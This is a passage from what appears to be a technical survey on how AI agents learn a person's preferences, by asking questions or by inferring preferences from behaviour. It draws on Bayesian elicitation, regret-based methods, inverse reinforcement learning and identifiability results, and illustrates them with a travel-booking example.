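A Bayesian agent allows for errors by lowering the probability of a ranking that conflicts with an answer instead of ruling it out. In the travel example, if the person answers "flight" to "flight or train?", the probability of the flight-first ranking rises from 0.40 to 1 if answers are always correct, and to 0.86 if 10% of answers are wrong.

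People probably make more errors when two options are nearly equally good. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) use two response models in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*. In one of them, the logistic model, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(*u*/τ), where *u* is the option's utility and τ sets the amount of noise. If the better of two options is ahead by τ, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 3τ, 95% of the time. Under this model, most errors occur between pairs where a mistake does little harm. But the agent needs an assumption about strength of preference to interpret even a simple comparison.

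The alternative is to treat every answer as a hard constraint and discard all utility functions that contradict it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, compared the two approaches on eight datasets with simulated answers. Hard constraints recovered the true preferences slightly better on seven of the eight when every answer was correct, but the Bayesian method did better on all eight when 30% were wrong. On two datasets, the constraint method did slightly worse with 80 answers than with 60, because the extra answers included more errors, and a single error can permanently rule out the true utility function.

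### Halving, information and value

A simple way to choose a question is to pick the one that splits the candidates' total probability most evenly. In the travel example, "flight or train?" and "flight or bus?" both split it 0.40 to 0.60, and "train or bus?" splits it 0.65 to 0.35. The agent should therefore ask one of the first two.

Information gain, a more general version of this idea, is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When answers are error-free, a question with two equally likely answers yields one bit, and a question whose answer the agent already knows yields nothing. "Flight or train?" yields 0.97 bits and "train or bus?" yields 0.93.

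Neither rule considers what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose a different traveller has one of these rankings:

| Candidate ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| train, flight, bus | 0.35 |
| train, bus, flight | 0.35 |
| flight, train, bus | 0.30 |

"Flight or bus?" splits the probability 0.65 to 0.35 and gains 0.93 bits of information. "Flight or train?" splits it 0.30 to 0.70 and gains 0.88 bits. An agent following either rule would therefore ask "flight or bus?". But the train remains the best booking whatever the traveller answers, so asking that question doesn't raise expected utility. "Flight or train?" always reveals the traveller's favourite, and asking it raises expected utility from 0.85 to 1 if the middle outcome has a utility of *m* = 0.5.

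Vendrov and colleagues score a question by its value of information, because often only a small part of the information about a person's preferences affects the recommendation.

If the agent looks only one question ahead, this score can still miss questions that are useful only together. Boutilier raised this problem for medical interviews, and Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin raised it again for product recommendations in *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2003). Suppose one of four flights is worth 1 to the traveller, the other three are worth 0, and a train is worth 0.6. The agent thinks each flight is equally likely to be the favourite. After a question that narrows the four flights to two, booking one of them has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the train's 0.6. The question therefore has no value by itself, although two such questions would identify the favourite and raise expected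 utility from 0.6 to 1. The halving rule does better here because it asks the first question even though the answer has no immediate benefit.

Planning several questions ahead avoids the problem but requires much more computation, because the number of possible sequences grows with every question and answer. Wang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Their program simulates many sequences of questions and answers, concentrating on those that have worked well so far. It asks the first question whose simulations had the best average result, then plans again after the answer.

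In simulations with up to ten options and eight questions, this rule left less uncertainty than six others, and its lead mostly grew with the number of questions. But the program plans its questions to reduce uncertainty about all of the person's preferences, which suits an agent that needs a full ranking. An agent that only has to book one ticket could still waste questions on whether someone whose first choice is the train prefers the flight or the bus.

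### Offers that double as questions

Scoring every possible question by its value is slow. A million products form about 500 billion pairs, and for each pair the agent must find the best recommendation after either answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for questions in which the person picks a favorite from several options.

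An agent can present a set of options as an offer, where the person gets whichever option they pick, or as a question, where the agent learns from the pick and may then recommend something else. The table shows the expected utility of both uses for each pair of tickets in the original travel example, with *m* = 0.5.

| Pair | As an offer | As a question |
|---|---|---|
| flight, train | 0.825 | 0.875 |
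| flight, bus | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| train, bus | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The best set of options to offer, here a flight or a bus, is also a best question to ask. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that this always holds if answers are error-free and the agent looks one question ahead. Asking the person to pick from a set is worth at least as much as offering them that set, because the agent can always book what they pick. Suppose the agent takes any such question and replaces each option with the ticket it would book after the person picked that option. If the agent offers this new set, the person can choose a ticket at least as good as the one the agent would have booked after the original question. The best offer is therefore worth as much as the best question.

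The replacement step also applies to the travel example, where the agent oddly books the bus when the traveller answers "train" to "flight or train?". Replacing the train with the bus gives the question "flight or bus?", which is just as valuable and lets the agent book whichever option the traveller chooses.

Repeating this step gives a fast search method called query iteration. It can stop at a set that isn't the best, but it usually finds a very good one. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), a summary by the same authors, reports computation times for 506 options. Finding the exact best question took two weeks and finding the exact best offer took two days, while query iteration took 0.05 seconds. When people's errors follow the logistic model, the best offer is still nearly the best question.

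For catalogues with millions of items, Vendrov and colleagues first build each question from imaginary products. Their program adjusts the products' features step by step to raise the question's value, then replaces each product with the most similar real one. The same method can design questions that mention only a few features, such as "a direct trip or a cheaper one?", which are easier to answer than comparisons of complete itineraries.

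### Questions about lotteries

Comparisons of guaranteed outcomes don't reveal *m*, but the agent can learn about it by asking: "Would you rather have your second choice for certain, or a lottery that gives you your favourite with probability *p* and otherwise your last choice?" Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. If the person takes the second choice, *m* is at least *p*. If they take the lottery, *m* is at most *p*.

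In the original travel example, the agent should book the train if *m* is above 0.2 and the flight if it is below. If *m* is the same under all three candidate rankings, the agent can find out which of the two to book by asking a lottery question with *p* = 0.2. The answer reveals nothing about the ranking, because the person would give the same answer whether their favorite was the flight, the train or the bus.

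Settling that choice may not help the traveller much. Suppose the agent considers *m* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5 equally likely. If it asks nothing, its best booking is the train, with an expected utility of 0.475. Asking the lottery question raises this to about 0.513, while asking "flight or train?" raises it to 0.825. The second question helps more because the agent learns more of the ranking and can book the favourite more often, while knowing *m* only helps it make a better guess.

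If *m* differs between candidates, the lottery question can reveal the ranking too. Suppose *m* is 0.1 for the flight-first candidate and 0.5 for the other two. At *p* = 0.2, only the flight-first traveller takes the lottery, so the agent learns the same thing it would have learned by asking "flight or train?" The answer still doesn't show whether one candidate's preferences are stronger than another's.

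### Asking to reduce the largest regret

An agent that has no probabilities for the candidates can score questions by minimax regret. For each possible answer, it calculates the lowest worst-case regret it could then achieve. The question's score is the highest of these values, and lower scores are better.

This rule can be too pessimistic. In the travel example, the train's largest possible regret is 1 − *m* before any questions. If the agent asks "flight or train?" and the traveller says "train", the bus-first and train-first rankings remain, and the best available regret is still 1 − *m*. The other two comparisons do no better. Under this rule, therefore, no single question has any value, although "flight or train?" raises expected utility by 0.25 at *m* = 0.5 and two questions would always be enough to eliminate the regret.

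*On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes the current-solution strategy, a rule that needs less computation. The agent asks the person to compare its current recommendation with the option responsible for that recommendation's largest possible regret. In the travel example, it would compare the train with either the flight or the bus. The strategy works well in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that regret will fall by any particular amount.

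*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses regret to choose questions for agents that make a sequence of choices. The agent starts with an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. It finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, then picks one of the rewards and asks the person whether it is above the midpoint of its limits. It can ask about a lottery instead, so that the person doesn't have to put a number on their preferences.

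Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about, using random problems with 50 unknown rewards. The first rule picks the reward with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits. The second also considers how often the agent's policy, or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, would collect that reward. The first rule reduced the total width of the gaps to 15.6% of its original value. The second reduced it only to 67.8%, but reduced regret much faster. With the second rule, the agent found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average, and proved a policy optimal in fewer than 100. It asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

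The second rule also did well on a task that assigns computing resources to servers. With this rule, the agent asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Two hundred questions is few for 900 rewards but far more than a traveller would answer. In a later paper, *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Regan and Boutilier simplify elicitation further by using the structure of rewards that are sums of separate parts.

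### Interactive value iteration

In Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, the agent initially knows only the order of the reward levels, *r*₁ < *r*₂ < … < *r*ₖ, and asks the person a question when it can't continue planning without the answer. The method builds on value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves its estimate of what each state is worth. Here the estimates are count vectors like those in Weng's 2011 paper.

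The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every state a vector of zeros. Set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, and start a list of constraints with the order of the levels.
2. For each action in a state, add the reward it brings to the discounted expected vector of the next state.
3. Compare this vector with the best one found so far for that state. If one has at least as high a running total at every level, counting from the top, keep it.
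4. If neither does, use a linear program to find the reward values, among those the constraints allow, that are least favourable to the first vector compared with the second. If the first vector is at least as good even then, keep it. Otherwise, run the same test for the second vector.
5. If both tests fail, ask the person which vector they prefer.
6. Keep the preferred vector and add the answer to the list as a new constraint.
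7. Repeat from step 2 until the vectors hardly change.

Suppose the three reward levels *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are a bus trip, a train trip and a flight, from worst to best. The question "*r*₁ + *r*₃ or 2*r*₂?" is then a choice between one bus trip plus one flight and two train trips. Neither option dominates, because the first has more flights (1 against 0) but the second has more trips by train or better (2 against 1).

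With *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₃ = 1, only *r*₂ is unknown. The first option is worth 1 and the second 2*r*₂, a difference of 1 − 2*r*₂. The linear program gives a minimum of −1 for this difference, when *r*₂ is 1. The reverse difference, 2*r*₂ − 1, also has a minimum of −1, when *r*₂ is 0. Neither option is always better, so the agent has to ask. If the traveller prefers the bus trip and the flight, the new constraint is *r*₂ ≤ 1/2, and if they prefer the two train trips, it is *r*₂ ≥ 1/2.

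That answer can settle later comparisons. Suppose the agent next compares one bus trip and two flights with three train trips. The difference is 2 − 3*r*₂. If the agent knows that *r*₂ ≤ 1/2, the difference is at least 1/2, and it doesn't have to ask. If it knows that *r*₂ ≥ 1/2, the difference could be positive or negative, so it asks again.

The number *r*₂ plays the same role as *m*, and the first question has the same threshold as a lottery question with *p* = 1/2. Asking about bundles of trips avoids mentioning probabilities, but like any comparison of counts, it assumes that the traveller doesn't care how the trips are combined.

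Weng's two-state example, where the best policy depends on the value of the small reward, shows how few questions the algorithm may need. In the first round, action *b* looks better because it brings the big reward and the agent knows nothing yet about later steps. In the second round, *a* gives one small reward and half a big one, while *b* gives 1.25 big ones, so the agent has to ask whether the small reward is worth more or less than 0.75 of a big one. If its true value is 0.5, the agent needs no further questions. If it is 0.9, the agent learns from a question in the third round that the value is above 0.8, and settles on *a*.

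Probabilities and discounting produce fractions, so most questions will include quantities such as 1.25 flights, which are awkward to ask a real person about. The algorithm also treats every answer as correct, so one mistake can permanently exclude the person's true preferences.

Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, but it can still be large. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* makes three changes:

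- **Delaying questions:** the agent calculates the vectors for all actions before asking anything. If a third action beats the first two, it never has to ask which of those two is better.
- **Ordering questions:** the agent first asks the question expected to rule out the most reward functions whichever answer it gets. It estimates this by drawing 5,000 reward functions that fit the answers so far and looking for the question that splits them most evenly.
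- **Tolerating early errors:** in the first rounds, the agent discards an action that is almost certain to be worse, even if the linear program can't quite prove it. The tolerance shrinks towards zero, so early mistakes don't stop the agent from finding the right policy in the end.

The paper tested the changes on the server task and on a simulated assistant that helps a person with dementia wash their hands. The assistant can do nothing, give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. The table gives the average number of questions asked over 20 runs as each change is added.

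| Version | Servers | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| with delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| with ordering as well | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| with early tolerance as well | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Delaying questions accounted for more than half of the reduction in questions in both tasks. Ordering saved another 22 questions in the server task and 37 in the assistance task, while early tolerance saved 21 and 7. These contributions may depend on the sequence in which the changes are added. On randomly generated problems, delay and tolerance together saved more questions than delay and ordering together.

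A caregiver would probably not answer 71 questions. In a preliminary test on random problems with 50 states, waiting three rounds before asking reduced the number of questions to about 25, but the agent had to track a set of vectors that can grow very quickly.

### Questions chosen with language models

Language models may be able to learn about a new person from fewer answers by drawing on what they have learned from other people. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) developed a system that turns a person's survey answers into a profile of 32 numbers and estimates the profile's uncertainty. The system uses this profile to adjust a language model's choices.

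The system chooses questions using a version of information gain. It estimates how much the answer to each question would help predict the person's answers to a set of target questions, so it doesn't ask about parts of the profile that are irrelevant to those targets. It stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question is only a small fraction of the expected gain from the first question.

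Xu and colleagues tested the method on American and British answers to the World Values Survey, with 131 questions to choose from. It stopped after about eight questions on average and kept 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that the full questionnaire gave. The standard method for adaptive tests, which describes each person by a single number, kept at most 42.2% with its own stopping rule. But the two methods differed in accuracy by only 1.65 percentage points, because even the full questionnaire improved predictions only modestly.

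The advantage also varied between datasets. On a survey about opinions and beliefs about the world, the system kept 62.5% of the improvement, which was not clearly better than the standard method's 58.3%. Adjusting the model to a person's profile could make it worse at predicting their answers when that person held the majority view. Survey answers about values may not help much in predicting which ticket someone would buy.

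*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent that does the task. After the agent uses a tool, such as a search of a shop's orders, the small model sees the result and can ask the user a question. As in CIGAsk, the training reward grows with how much the reply raises the probability of the right answer, which here is the user's true goal. Not asking earns zero, and a question that only adds confusion can earn a negative reward.

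Deng and colleagues used a strict simulated user that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the simulated user had revealed its goal in reply to vague questions, the model could have earned high rewards without learning to ask good ones.

The trained model raised five agents' average success rate on shopping and airline tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. The trained model helped most on airline tasks, although it was trained only on shopping tasks. When the researchers forced it to ask more questions, the success rate rose at first and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because irrelevant exchanges distracted the agent.

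Better questions could not have raised success much further for at least one of these agents. It succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with the trained model's help and 18% when it received the user's full goal at the start, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information.

### Whether honest answers pay

All these methods assume that people don't mislead the agent on purpose. But a person can gain from a false answer even when the agent has no interests of its own.

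Suppose *m* is 0.1 in the original travel example and the agent asks "train or bus?". If the traveller says "train", the flight-first and train-first rankings remain. The flight is then the best booking, because flight-first is more likely and second choices are worth little. A train-first traveller who answers honestly therefore gets the flight, which they like least. If they falsely say "bus", they get the bus, their second choice. This happens because the agent treats the answer as evidence rather than as an instruction.

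The agent can avoid this problem by offering "flight or bus?" and booking whichever the traveller picks. Each candidate then does best by naming the ticket they prefer. This is also the most valuable question in the example, so the agent loses nothing by asking it. With a series of questions, though, an early answer may influence later offers.

In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, Echenique and Prasad (2019) study how to choose questions in economic experiments that pay participants based on their choices. In one common design, an experimenter offers a choice between a lottery and a small guaranteed sum, then raises the sum until the participant accepts it. Afterward, the experimenter picks one of these offers at random and pays out what the participant chose.

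Suppose a participant values the lottery at 50 cents. Accepting 50 cents gives them something worth 50 cents whichever question the experimenter picks, while waiting for 60 cents gives them a chance of 60 cents and otherwise the lottery, so they do better by waiting. Echenique and Prasad show that, under fairly mild assumptions, people who value the lottery more also wait longer, so the experimenter can work out the true value from the exaggerated one. They also give a payment rule, based only on the participant's final decision, under which participants do best by answering honestly and the experimenter can halve the range of possible values with each question.

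In another example, a participant buys claims that each pay out if one of two possible events happens, and thinks the second event has a 70% chance. The participant can first buy one unit of either claim. The experimenter then raises the price of the chosen claim to find out how confident the participant is, lets them choose again, and pays out one of the two choices at random. An honest participant buys the second claim both times, for an expected payout of 0.6125. A participant who first pretends to favour the first claim can then buy the second more cheaply, for an expected payout of 0.675. A traveller would have the same reason to hide a liking for flights from a shopping agent that raised its prices after learning about it.

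Giving people a reason to answer honestly can require many more questions. Echenique and Prasad's general method searches exhaustively through the possible preferences, and the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. For learning what probabilities someone gives to a set of events, they found a method that needs only slightly more questions than the fastest methods that ignore the incentive to lie. With this method, the experimenter sets in advance a limit on how much anyone can gain by lying.

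## Inferring the ranking from what the person does

An agent can also learn about a person without asking anything. A booking agent might have the traveller's old tickets, or see the traveller take a train when they could have taken a bus. Gathering this evidence takes none of the person's time. But the traveller wasn't trying to tell the agent anything, and may have acted out of habit, by mistake or in a moment of weakness.

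### From one choice to a new belief

To infer the ranking from an observed choice, the agent needs a choice model, an assumption about how the person's preferences, beliefs and errors produce what they do. The model gives the probability of that choice under each candidate ranking, and the agent then applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose the agent sees the traveller take a train when a bus was the only alternative, and assumes that people pick their preferred option 90% of the time.

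| Candidate ranking | Before | Chance of taking the train | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight, train, bus | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.58 |
| bus, train, flight | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.06 |
| train, bus, flight | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.36 |

Although the traveller took a train, the flight-first ranking is now the most likely by a wide margin. Both the flight-first and train-first rankings put the train above the bus, and the flight-first ranking was more probable to begin with. If the middle outcome has a utility of *m* = 0.5, the train is still the best booking, with an expected utility of 0.68 against 0.58 for the flight.

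A fixed error rate ignores how much better one ticket is than the other. The most common choice model, called the exponential or Boltzmann model, applies the logistic model of noisy answers to actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a version in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), with α in place of 1/τ. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they come closer to always taking the best action. With two options, they take the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α × gap)), where the gap is the difference in expected utility.

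At *m* = 0.5, the gap between train and bus is 0.5 for every candidate, and an α of about 4.4 reproduces the 90% in the table. At *m* = 0.1 with the same α, a flight-first traveller only slightly prefers the train to the bus, and takes the train 61% of the time. A train-first traveller takes it 98% of the time and a bus-first traveller 2%. After the same observation, the probabilities are about 0.49 for flight-first, 0.01 for bus-first and 0.50 for train-first, instead of 0.58, 0.06 and 0.36.

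The model also limits what the agent can learn about the strength of a preference, because α and the gap appear only as a product. If someone takes the train over the bus 73% of the time, that product is about 1. They could have a weak preference and a high α, or a strong preference and a low α.

### The same act with the opposite meaning

Now suppose the agent assumes that the traveller picks their preferred option only 10% of the time. The products become 0.040, 0.315 and 0.025, and the probabilities about 0.11, 0.83 and 0.07. At *m* = 0.5, the agent should book the bus. A steady cause of error can lead a person to usually choose the option they like less. The traveller's employer might use a booking system that preselects the train, or the traveller might wrongly believe that the bus takes twice as long.

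Watching for longer doesn't help. Suppose the traveller takes the train on nine trips out of ten. That record is equally likely from someone who prefers the train and errs 10% of the time and from someone who prefers the bus and errs 90% of the time. Suppose also that the agent starts out 95% sure that the error rate is 10% and gives the other 5% to the 90% rate. After thousands of such trips, it will be about 97% sure that the traveller prefers the train, and it will never get any surer, because its remaining doubt depends only on what it assumed at the start.

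Behaviour alone does not determine both a person's ranking and the way they err, however much of it an agent observes. Statisticians would say that behaviour does not identify both.

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a person's reward function from their behaviour in a Markov decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish this problem from two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless because it concerns only the arbitrary zero point and unit of the rewards. The second arises when reward functions that differ in ways that matter recommend the same behaviour in one environment. The agent can resolve it by watching the person in enough other environments if the person never errs, but those observations may not be enough if the person does err.

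### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an agent could pick the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, as scientists usually do when, as often happens, several explanations fit the data. In their model, each explanation pairs a reward function with a planner, which contains all the person's reasoning and biases and turns the reward function into a policy. A pair fits if it produces the policy the agent has observed.

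Any reward function fits the observed policy when paired with a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward function. Even perfect knowledge of what the person does therefore excludes no reward function. Without further assumptions, whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

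Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Some absurd pairs turn out to be very short. For a traveller who always takes the train, they include these:

- The traveller wants nothing and takes trains automatically.
- The traveller's only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they then do.
- The traveller hates everything they do and always picks the worst available action.

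Each of these programs needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No program for a pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because a small addition would turn it into a program for the behaviour itself.

The agent can also take any sensible pair of planner and reward function, put a minus sign in front of the reward function, and have the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it. The program is hardly any longer and the behaviour is identical, but an agent that served the reversed reward function would give the person what they least want. In the exponential model, this reversal corresponds to reversing all the utilities and making α negative. In the travel example, it corresponds to an error rate of 90%.

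Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible pair is probably much more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as an error also vary between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument.

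The conjecture is open to doubt. A sensible account of a person can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. The absurd pairs would then have to contain the sensible account plus a few extra lines. Similarly, one can replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

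Even if this objection is right, it helps the agent only a little. The usual conversion from program length to probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so an absurd pair that is a few bits longer keeps a noticeable share. The reversed pair is about as short as the original on any view. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what the traveller will do, since every pair that fits gives the same predictions, but it matters to an agent that has to choose for the traveller, because the pairs differ on which ticket is best.

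People nevertheless judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and they often agree in these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. An agent therefore has to start with some. How well it can then infer the person's ranking depends on how well its assumptions fit that person, how varied the situations it can observe are, and whether it can ask the person questions.

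### Random errors and systematic ones

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person's errors are random. They treat inverse reinforcement learning as a way to elicit preferences by watching. They start with a prior over reward functions and another over α, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance how careful the person is. Their program draws a reward function and an α, works out how such a person would behave, and calculates the probability of the observed actions. The higher this probability is compared with that of the last draw it kept, the more likely the program is to keep the new draw. After thousands of rounds, the kept draws approximate the posterior.

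The agent then follows the best policy for the rewards it has inferred, and this policy can be better than the person's own. In simulations on random decision processes and random mazes, the inferred policy scored higher than the demonstrator's on the demonstrator's own reward function, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average. The agent can do better than the person because random errors average out. If a traveller choosing between two tickets picks the one they prefer 90% of the time, an agent that watches five trips and then always books the ticket chosen more often will be right 99% of the time.

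However, the simulated demonstrators made errors according to the same exponential formula that the method assumed. People's errors are often systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same choice repeatedly, and an agent that expects only random errors will conclude that they want to smoke.

Evans and colleagues therefore allow for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. They model the abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the utility of an outcome *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*). At *k* = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110, still a day away, is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100.

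Some people foresee such changes of mind and others don't. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a map that shows a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Her route makes sense if she prefers the café but didn't expect to be tempted. In that case, she likes the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the donuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store, which suggests that she expects to be tempted.

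If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have been heading there because she thought it was open. The program gives a probability to each combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise that could explain what she did.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of people who saw the same routes. A group of 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had not seen that evidence, wrote their own explanations. They favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, and the program's three best-supported explanations matched theirs.

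In the last experiment, someone goes to the donut store twice and to the café once, taking a route to the café that avoids temptation. A program that allows only random errors infers that the person prefers donuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. With a margin of error of seven points, that is not a clear majority. The experiment also compares the program only with other people's guesses, because there was no real walker whose preference could be checked.

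The program also contains a normative assumption. It treats the person's wish for the café, formed at a distance, as their real preference and the temptation of the donuts up close as a bias. Many people would agree, but someone had to decide this before the program processed any behavioural data.

People may also err because they are still learning, like a traveller trying out the trains and buses on a new route. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice eventually disappears. The observer can infer which action the learner prefers in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. If the learner follows the exponential model, the paper also bounds the error in the whole inferred reward function, and the bound depends on how often the learner visits each state. But the exponential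 model assumes that people know exactly how good each action is, which a learner doesn't know yet.

A more accurate model of people's errors can help an agent infer their rankings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI models with human feedback, reviews earlier work in which modelling systematic errors gave better results than assuming perfect rationality. It also warns against using one level of rationality for a whole type of situation. An agent that discounts every choice made where a bias is common also discounts the choices of people who avoided the bias.

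### Why hard decisions reveal more

A traveller who chooses between a guaranteed train seat and a standby ticket that leads to either the flight or the bus is in effect answering a standard gamble. If their ranking is flight, train, bus, and they refuse a 60% chance of the flight but accept a 75% chance, *m* is between those two probabilities. If the chance is zero or 100%, everyone with this ranking makes the same choice, so the agent learns nothing about *m*.

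*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. In its main example, an emergency-room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. An observer who knows these probabilities can therefore find *c* from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

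The observer needs at most ln(2/δ)/(*p* × ε) decisions to find *c* to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where *p* measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If the probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *p* = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, about 740 decisions are enough. If there are no cases near the threshold, the observer can't find *c* this precisely, however many decisions it sees.

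The observer can sometimes find *c* even when the doctor is imperfect. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, it can estimate the probability of a heart attack from those two readings and find *c* with the same number of decisions. If it doesn't know which readings the doctor ignores, it can still find *c* under an extra technical condition, but halving the margin of error may then take about four times as many decisions. If the observer knows only that the doctor's results are close to the best possible, and not what kind of mistake the doctor makes, it can't determine *c* exactly even with unlimited data.

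Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the decision-maker maximises expected utility. A traveller who misjudges their chances on a standby ticket would give a misleading value of *m*.

### Watching the person in different environments

A single environment may never offer the choices that would distinguish two candidates. If a traveller refuses an even chance of flight or bus and takes the sure train, *m* could be 0.6 or 0.9. The difference matters if a standby ticket with a 75% chance of the flight goes on sale, because the traveller would want it if *m* were 0.6 but not if it were 0.9.

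Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study how to infer a person's attitude to risk from what they do over a series of decisions. They assume that the agent knows the reward of each step, for instance in money, but not how much the person values different totals. In one of their examples, someone can take €50 for sure or gamble on getting either €150 or nothing. Many people would gamble if they had already earned €1,000, but take the €50 if they had earned nothing.

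Most models in inverse reinforcement learning assume that a person's choice depends only on the current state, so they can't represent someone whose choices also depend on past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task, and 10 of them changed their choices depending on how much they had already collected. The group was small and the decisions were hypothetical, but a model that leaves out past earnings would have been wrong about most of the participants.

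Lazzati and Metelli prove that two attitudes to risk can fit the same behaviour perfectly but have no best policy in common once the environment changes. They also prove that knowing a person's optimal behaviour in every possible environment of a given size would identify their attitude exactly. No agent will ever observe behaviour in all of those environments, but observing it in each new one can rule out some of the remaining attitudes.

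Reward functions have the same weakness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial way to fit any behaviour perfectly, which is to set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. But these rewards mix the pleasure of an action with the value of what it leads to. Suppose a traveller walks to the old bus station every morning because the trains leave from next door. This method gives the walk itself a high reward. If the trains move across town, an agent using these rewards will still send the traveller to the old station. Experiments that change the environment can reveal the mistake.

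An agent that can only watch has to wait for such changes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a biased user can look exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with differently scaled rewards. An agent that can vary the options it shows has a better chance of telling them apart. Varying the options still fails if the person errs in the same way everywhere, like a traveller who always chooses the opposite of what they prefer.

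### Separating what people want from what they believe

A travel agent often knows things the traveller doesn't, such as that a connection no longer runs. To use this knowledge, the agent has to separate what the traveller wants from what they wrongly believe.

*Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies this problem for an agent that shows a person two short clips of behaviour and asks which they prefer. In the paper's example, the person wants a character on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and every step has a small cost. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps along another route. The person will prefer A if they believe that leaving the grid on the left brings the character back on the right, near the treasure, but will prefer B if they believe that the left side is a dead end.

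What the agent infers depends on how its choice model scores the clips:

- **Partial return** adds up the rewards within the clip. This gives −1 for A and −2 for B, so A should win whatever the person believes.
- **Cumulative advantage** measures how good each step is compared with the best available one. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and picks A. An agent that knows better, and assumes that the person does too, will infer that they like being on the left.
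- **Bootstrapped return** adds up the rewards within the clip and then adds the value that the person expects from the point where it ends, even if that expectation is wrong. The agent can then explain the choice of A by a high expected value on the left, without inventing a reward there.

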